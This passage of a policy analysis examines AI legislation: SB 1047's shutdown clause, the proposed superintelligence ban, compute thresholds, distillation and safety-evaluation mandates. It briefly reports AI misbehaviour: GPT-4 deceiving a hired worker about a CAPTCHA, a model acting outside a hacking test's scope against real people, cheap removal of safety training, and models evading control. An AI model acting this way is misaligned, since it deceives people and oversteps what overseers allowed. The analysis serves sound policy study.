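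The same belief weakens the definition that Osmond and Jego offer to drafters, which describes an agentic system as one "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Under a literal reading, an agent that broke through its guardrails would no longer meet the definition, so the law would stop covering it just when it became dangerous.

### SB 1047's shutdown and derivative clauses

Legislators fixed technical clauses in California's SB 1047 under pressure, although the bill never became law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The original definition covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers that a person held or controlled, but did not clearly say that this person had to be the developer. People who build on published weights feared that developers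 would have to shut down copies on other people's computers.

Wiener narrowed the clause over the following months. The version that the legislature passed defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, along with any copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer could comply with this, but it excluded copies that strangers run on their own computers. A shutdown switch might matter most for those copies, because nobody can monitor them.

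That gap looks deliberate, because no wording could have closed it without stopping open release. The bill instead dealt with published weights before their release. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties.

The objection continued after the correction. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* that the "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on software that might disappear. Wiener had already said publicly that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. An aide who relied on Li's standing in the field without checking the current draft would have passed on an outdated complaint.

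The treatment of derivatives changed more often. At first, any modified copy counted as a derivative, so the original developer could have been responsible for a model that another company had largely remade. Under a mid-2024 amendment, a copy no longer counted if modifying it had taken at least a quarter of the original training compute. But someone who fine-tunes a published model may not know how much compute the original took. The next version used a fixed figure, 3 × 10^25 operations, which anyone could compare with their own records.

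In August, legislators added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, this would have changed almost nothing. A leading chip rented for about $2 to $3 an hour, so reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost roughly $40 million to $60 million, well above the new minimum. The clause served mainly to reassure small companies, so it was a political measure rather than a technical error.

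Below those thresholds, the original developer kept some responsibility for what others did with the model. This is less unfair than it seems, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer can do the same before publishing the weights and test how the model then behaves. No developer can guarantee what others will do with a model, and the final bill required only reasonable care.

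Later drafters have relied more on general terms. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 defines "material modification" and "substantial modification", according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. General terms stay useful longer than numerical thresholds, but they leave companies less certain about how the law applies to them. SB 53 sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning, so a company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model has to work out whether it counts as having trained one itself.

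Newsom mentioned neither clause in his veto message of 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

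The point about small models is fair. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and drops the shutdown duty. He had evidently come to accept a size threshold with lighter duties.

### What the superintelligence bill would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. The bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

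The central definition appears to have improved before the sponsors introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The word "match" was a problem because developers already sell AI that roughly equals people at many tasks. Three weeks later, the bill text instead specified a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A separate part of the definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

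As the sponsors and reporters describe them, neither version specifies which humans an AI system should be compared with. A system could beat the average adult at most tasks years before it beat the best specialist at each of them.

The bigger difficulty is the bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason reports that the bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with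 even one of these traits.

Reason objects that this would criminalize AI that leading developers already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

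Reason's reading of the language on research is plausible but not certain. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, which current models don't do, or doing some of the steps, which they do every day. Companies whose staff risked prison would have to assume the broader meaning.

The deception trait is harder to defend. In a test OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight to explain why it needed help with a CAPTCHA. If deceiving a person once is enough to qualify, the ban would cover models much weaker than the ones the sponsors are worried about. "Uplift" has a similar problem unless the bill sets a baseline, since a search engine also gives some help to someone designing a weapon.

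The sponsors argue that the law has to apply before superintelligence exists. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible. On this view, a ban on the finished system alone would come too late, so the traits mark the point at which developers must stop. Casar said that no other industry operates under only voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. The bill also has supporters inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence, "we shouldn't be playing such games."

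The sponsors' press release also shows that they covered today's leading models deliberately. They knew what these models could do, and they want developers to stop. Reason is right about how much the bill covers, but its example shows a policy it opposes rather than a technical misunderstanding.

The effects on everyone else seem less deliberate. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. Yet a ban on possession could apply to a hospital that runs a downloaded model with one listed trait, or a university that keeps a deceptive model to study it, unless another clause exempts them. The pause would end once the new department had set its rules, but the published accounts of the bill include no end date for the ban on these traits.

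Drafters could avoid most of these side effects while keeping the sponsors' aim. They could apply the traits only to models above the bill's compute threshold and exempt possession for testing. They could also require a report and a government review when a model has one of the traits, before any prohibition applies. Stan notes that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, which fits a duty to report better than a prison sentence.

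How precise a term must be depends on what the law does with it. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, also uses the phrase "artificial superintelligence", but it does so in describing a testing program that would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach it, according to the text on congress.wiki. Researchers can start such a study with a rough definition and refine it as they learn more, but a prosecutor needs one that a defendant could have understood in advance.

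Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. His aides will have to decide whether the ban covers a model that writes part of its successor's training code, since developers already use models this way.

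## Compute thresholds: what they measure and how they go out of date

When a law uses words such as "deceive" and "uplift," developers and prosecutors can argue about what it covers. A compute threshold replaces most of that argument with a number that engineers can estimate. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers find ways to build capable models with less compute.

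### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations.

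A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but only about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law doesn't treat it as a frontier model.

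The formula works for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token, so the smaller figure is the right one to use in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a third of the EU threshold. An aide who used the advertised size would get about 6 × 10^25, or six times the threshold.

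Another method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the AI Act, give the example of an image model that used 200,000 chip-hours. The chips had a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and achieved half of it, so the total comes to about 10^23 operations.

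A regulator can ask for both estimates and compare them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, lists this comparison as one possible way to check a developer's figure, along with protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a model honestly reported at 8 × 10^24 could be slightly above the 10^25 threshold. It also expects developers to make the estimate before a large training run, because they have to reserve the computers in advance. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

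### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. The American figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Department of Commerce to define the models that developers had to report. Until the department did so, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this definition as a placeholder.

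President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its placeholder threshold remains in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act. None of the four kept the lower threshold for biology. They cover only models trained on broad data, so a specialized model for designing viruses could fall outside all of them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that most supporters of California's SB 1047 treated 10^26 as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. They add that nothing in the machine learning literature suggests that models above this threshold are especially likely to be capable of catastrophic harm. They also call the threshold 10^26 "floating point operations per second", which confuses a total with a speed. The rest of their sentence shows that they know the difference, but an aide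 could easily copy the phrase into a briefing.

EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. The Commission said at the time that this figure captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the day. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds seems to reflect a choice to regulate the best existing models in the EU and the next ones in the United States.

### Why legislators chose compute

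Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny, because it rises with a model's abilities and risks and developers can quantify it early. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, add in a study with the same main title that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold puts the burden on companies with a lot of money.

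Compute is also a better guide than a model's size alone. The Commission's guidelines compare two small models, one with 3.8 billion weights and one with 600 million. The smaller one took more compute to train, about 1.3 × 10^23 operations compared with 7.5 × 10^22, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

The main advantage of compute thresholds over testing is that a regulator can learn about a planned model before there are any weights to test, steal or use internally.

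Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose, partly because companies start adjusting their behavior to the metric. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine. It is much better suited to this than to deciding which models are dangerous.

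### What counts toward the total

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, when legislators first proposed thresholds, people in the field assumed that pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute, so it hardly mattered whether a law counted the rest. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10% to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. A developer close to a threshold now needs to know exactly which compute to count.

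The compute counted for a model can depend heavily on whether it includes generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a developer has a model generate 100 practice solutions of equal length, then trains a model of the same size on the best ten. For each weight and each token of a solution's length, generating the 100 solutions takes about 200 operations and training on the ten takes about 60. Including generation makes the total for this stage more than four times as large.

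The FRONTIER Act text published by the U.S. House of Representatives counts compute from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The EU guidelines start with a broader rule, counting all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then list exceptions.

| Computation | FRONTIER Act | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
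| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training the larger model used to teach a smaller one (distillation) | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | Not mentioned | Does not count |
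| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Does not count |

The exception for safety tests is sensible, since more testing shouldn't bring a developer closer to regulation. The exception for public data is easier to exploit. A developer could lower its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it used, although this would also give the data to its competitors.

Both sets of rules add up the compute from repeated rounds of training by the same developer, so the company has to keep a running total. For example, a model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations and is updated five times, with 5 × 10^24 operations per update, reaches 1.05 × 10^26. It then becomes a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act without a large new training run.

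Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, which leaves it unclear whether the lost work counts. A model that keeps learning after release would make it hard to separate training from use. A covered model might also invent a better training method that lets its developer build an equally capable model below the threshold.

These questions have reasonable answers, but legislators can't foresee every such question, and the states could answer them differently. The Commission can revise its guidelines without amending the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce a short list of subjects for regulations, which doesn't include a method for counting compute. Adding it would be a small change and would spare Congress from settling the details in the bill.

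### When a second company trains the model further

A second company can also continue training a published model. SB 1047 had a separate compute figure for this case, but the FRONTIER Act has none. If the original run took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning the model has arguably trained a model above 10^26. It would then have to report incidents to the government and publish a transparency report on its version.

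The sponsors probably didn't want this. The words "other substantial modification" suggest that trivial changes shouldn't matter, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days. But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and one of its examples is releasing the weights. Releasing weights involves no training, so the definition gives a company little help in deciding which training to count.

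The EU guidelines use a fraction instead. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

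The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. As a result, a company could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify the large model in the example without becoming its provider, even though a new model that took this much compute would be above the EU threshold. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original compute, and none would exceed the limit. The Commission could still step in, because the fraction is only an indicator and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

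The one-third rule still appears to apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and notes that most fine-tuning falls well below it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, treats the guidelines as current and reports no change to the thresholds in the "Digital Omnibus", the amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted this year. But the firm dates the guidelines to 2026, while the Commission published them in July 2025, so a company close to the limit should check the Commission's own text. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

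### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as choosing better data or changing a model's design. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI models, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is close to a threefold fall each year. In 2025, Epoch researchers and colleagues compared models across many benchmarks and found a somewhat faster rate.

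If an ability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the figures look like this:

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, a developer could build a model with the same ability using about a ninth of the compute, and American law would no longer cover it. An equally able model built after three years would fall below the EU's threshold as well.

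The rate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the progress since 2012 came from a few large changes whose benefits grow with scale, and that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. Legislators therefore shouldn't write an automatic threefold annual cut into a statute. But even if the compute requirement only halved each year, it would fall to a quarter of its original level in two years, and a legislature can easily take that long to amend a law.

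Newer models also no longer always use more training compute than older ones. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it focused more on the later stages of training.

### Distillation

Distillation is faster than waiting for better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model R1, to fine-tune a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had published. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the small model with reinforcement learning instead, it solved only 47%.

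Alibaba's model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. Even if DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, fine-tuning on them would have added only about 10^21, so the finished model was well below both thresholds. The EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger model for a practical reason, which is that a developer that learns from another company's model may not know how much compute that model took to train. But leaving it out means the threshold doesn't reflect where the small model got its ability.

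New York's legislators originally tried to close this gap. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models and that the March 2026 amendments removed them to match California's wording. Consistency between states makes compliance easier, but here it narrowed the Act's coverage.

One high test score doesn't show that a distilled model has all the abilities of its teacher. Small models usually store fewer facts and do worse on tasks unlike their training examples. A small model still matters for a law on catastrophic risk if it inherits even one dangerous ability.

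### Inference compute

A third problem is that the same weights can do more when the user pays for more computation. OpenAI designed o1, released in September 2024, to take advantage of this, and also sold a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that SB 1047 would have covered o1-mini, although the model beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at both.

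The effect extends to dangerous tasks. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported tests in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved its results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no special skill. A law that counts only training compute would treat the two budgets the same.

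Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't fix this. Customers decide how long a model works on each task, so the sum would depend mostly on how popular the model was. A legislator worried about developers using their own models heavily could instead require them to test those models with a large amount of inference compute, or could count all the compute each company uses.

### How many models are above each line

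The largest training runs keep growing, so more models pass a fixed threshold each year, even as a given ability takes less compute to reach. Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays that report's finding that the largest runs probably passed that figure in 2025. Epoch, which Maldonado cites, projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

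The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covers more models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The EU also uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and that its provider therefore has some basic duties. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that lower threshold and another 126 that might be.

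Maldonado argues that covering 200 models would impose a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The number of models overstates the burden, because a few companies train many of them and can reuse the same safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A legislator would do better to ask how many companies would have duties for the first time, and how much those duties would cost them.

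### Who can move a threshold, and in which direction

A fixed threshold therefore eventually misses small models that can do what the first covered models could do, and covers large ones that are no longer among the most capable. Whether to lower or raise it depends on the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to cover any model with a given capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while those who want to cover only the leading developers should raise it.

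| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years; changes take effect after at least 180 days |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Up or down | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with advice from the state's technology department | Up or down | Advice every year; changes need a new law |

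The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Act only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. If the Under Secretary found in 2029 that developers could build a catastrophically dangerous model with 4 × 10^24 operations, the official could only leave the threshold at 10^26 and ask Congress to change the law.

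Other parts of the bill make this gap more serious. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to stop work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it meets the bill's definition of a frontier model. The bill would also displace the state laws, so if the federal threshold became too high, California might not be able to regulate the models that fall below it.

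There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. At 2024 rental prices, 10^26 operations cost roughly $130 million to $200 million. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost about $16 million to $25 million in 2030, which many start-ups could afford. The bill lets an official spare them without waiting for Congress. It also prevents an agency from extending its authority to companies Congress never voted to regulate, and gives investors some certainty.

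Someone could also argue that dangerous abilities will appear first in the largest models, giving governments and companies a few years to prepare before a small company can reproduce them. The argument may hold for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It's less convincing for biological weapons, because new vaccines and better surveillance take much longer to put in place than a software update.

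The argument about small companies is a better reason to allow raising the threshold than to ban lowering it. The bill already limits the heavier duties to companies that spend at least $1 billion, so a small developer above the line would mostly have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Congress could allow reductions but require a public finding of catastrophic risk and a long notice period. The earlier discussion draft was more flexible in one respect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have recommended each year whether to update key definitions.

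The EU has more ways to adjust. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It can also designate an individual model below 10^25. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that the model is among the most capable, for example with benchmark scores. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than as proof that there is none.

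These powers help only if officials use them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April, Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The rules became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and Mayer Brown's update three days earlier didn't mention a new threshold. Without one, the Commission's staff may have to judge dozens of rebuttals one at a time.

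The EU's approach also depends more on how a model compares with the frontier than on how dangerous it is. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the guidelines confirm that this level will change over time. A model that was among the best in 2026 could drop out of the category by 2029 while remaining just as dangerous. The Commission could still designate it for an equivalent impact, such as a very large number of users, but the definition doesn't guarantee coverage.

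California's annual review has no such bias, since the technology department can recommend raising or lowering the threshold. But the threshold doesn't change until legislators pass a bill, and companies above and below the proposed threshold will lobby them as they consider it.

### Spending tiers and rules for companies

Most legislators can judge spending more easily than compute, and accountants already know how to audit it. The FRONTIER Act's two spending tiers, $1 billion and $10 billion over 36 months, average about $330 million and $3.3 billion a year. The totals include spending by affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid a tier by splitting its research between subsidiaries.

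These tiers don't fix the compute threshold, because a company enters them only after it has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Even then, the safety framework it must publish applies only to its frontier models. A developer that spends $20 billion could distill a larger model into a highly capable one below the threshold and leave the smaller model out of the framework, unless the law counted the larger model's compute toward the smaller model's total.

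Because the tiers also have revenue tests, a laboratory that spends several billion dollars on research but has almost no revenue would fall into neither tier. That exemption makes sense for a struggling start-up, but it would also cover a well-funded company that keeps its best model for internal use. Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the tiers, so a developer just below $1 billion could become subject to heavier duties by testing more. Few companies would change their plans because of this, but the drafters could easily exclude such spending.

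Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base regulation on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on advanced AI research. It has no compute or revenue test, and its spending threshold is about three times that of the FRONTIER Act's lower tier. They compare the approach to American regulation of banks, whose products change quickly and can go from safe to risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

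Their main argument is that many serious risks aren't tied to any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold. A rule for the whole company can address all of these risks. It would also have covered o3-mini without anyone estimating its training compute. The leading companies change more slowly than their products, so legislators would probably need to update a spending figure less often than a compute threshold.

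The proposal's weak point is that a spending test would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Fine-tuning an open model or distilling a commercial one can cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other rules may still have a role, and they see a high threshold as an advantage because regulators have few technical staff. Their proposal is strongest if the first dangerous models come from the companies that spend the most, which seems likely, and if someone else deals with the copies that follow.

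Their definition of advanced AI research, meant only as an illustration, would also be hard to apply. It refers to models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so lawyers would have to argue about what a typical human can do before they could add up the spending. A list of eligible costs, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be easier to use.

### Definitions based on what a model can do

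The most direct approach is to regulate models that have dangerous abilities, however much compute it took to train them. SB 1047 briefly included a version of this. In May 2024, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As algorithms improved, the law would have covered models trained with less compute, without an amendment.

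Lawmakers later replaced this clause with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that this switched the protection from guarding against covering too little as training became more efficient to guarding against covering too much as computing became cheaper. The change made almost no difference in 2024, because any model above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million, so an aide who checked the clause only against existing models would have missed its main effect.

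Maldonado wants Congress to tell CAISI to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, with a process for regular updates. Such a definition fits the purpose of the law better than any compute figure. But a developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training, and experts disagree about how to test for some dangerous traits. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has less reason to look for a dangerous ability if finding it brings new legal duties. The law would therefore have to require testing first, and it would still need some simple way to decide who has to test.

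Several approaches combine the two. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend costly safety evaluations only for models that pass a basic capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The White House order of June 2026 skips the first filter and relies on classified tests. This avoids using a number that goes out of date, but developers can't tell in advance whether the order will apply to them. That uncertainty is a much smaller problem in a voluntary program than in a law with fines of $1 million a day.

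### What a legislator needs to know to choose

A legislator doesn't need the formula to choose between these designs, but does need a few facts that an aide can get from an agency or a research group in an afternoon:

- **Coverage today.** Which companies and models does the proposed line cover, by name, and which is the most capable model just below it?
- **The rate of change.** How much compute did the ability that worries the legislator take two years ago, and how much does it take now?
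- **The cheapest route.** Could someone reach that ability by fine-tuning or distilling an existing model, and what would it cost?
- **The power to update.** Who can move the line without a new law, and can they move it down as well as up?

The right kind of law depends on who could produce a dangerous ability and what the legislator wants the threshold to do. If only a few very large companies can produce the ability, a test based on company spending is simple and will last for some years. If a small company could soon copy it for a few million dollars, the law needs a capability clause or a regulator who can lower the threshold. A legislator who mainly wants early notice of the next big training run can keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, if somebody has written down what counts toward it.

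## Evaluation mandates: what a test result can and cannot show

A compute threshold determines which developers have to assess their models, but not what they should test for. People use "safety testing" to mean three quite different things.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a computer network. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it admits or hides that it failed at a task. A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold up against someone trying to get past them. These protections include training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous answers with filters, and monitoring suspicious accounts.

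A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will do on others. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, testers try to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in these tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how well either model can hack, or whether it cuts corners on ordinary tasks when it has the chance. OpenAI tests behavior in a separate alignment evaluation, and the results can keep staff from using a model internally.

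A test designed to measure a model's capability can also produce evidence about its propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a UK test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs.

### Which questions the laws ask

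American laws mostly concern capability and safeguards. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's published framework has to cover both. It has to address propensity only as it bears on the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum found largely the same requirements in the New York and Illinois laws.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly covers a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

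| Instrument | Capability | Propensity | Safeguards | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, against the developer's own thresholds | Only the risk of a model getting around oversight in internal use | Yes | No audit; the developer describes how it uses third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | No audit |
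| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yearly audit of compliance |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, against the developer's own thresholds | Only the risk of a model evading control | Yes | Yearly audit of compliance, plus an IVO for the largest developers |

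The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, concern only a model's capabilities. An update that made a model more likely to deceive its users but no more capable would not cross any threshold. The developer might still have to mention the change in its regular summary of risks from internal use, because the bill counts a model's evasion of control as a possible source of catastrophe.

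The bill does set a baseline for help with weapons. It counts only assistance that isn't publicly available, so a test showing that a model can correctly explain something dangerous isn't enough.

None of the American texts names a test or a passing score. One developer could assess a model by asking it a few hundred questions in a chat window, and another could spend months trying to draw out its most dangerous abilities. Both could truthfully report that they had tested the model and found nothing above their thresholds.

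### Elicitation, and what a failed task means

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. They can rewrite the instructions, connect the model to better tools, let it work longer, run it many times, or fine-tune it so that it stops refusing. If they do little of this, a capable model can get a low score and look safe.

A success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still be able to do it. In early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If a model's true success rate is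 30%, a single attempt will fail 70% of the time, and three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

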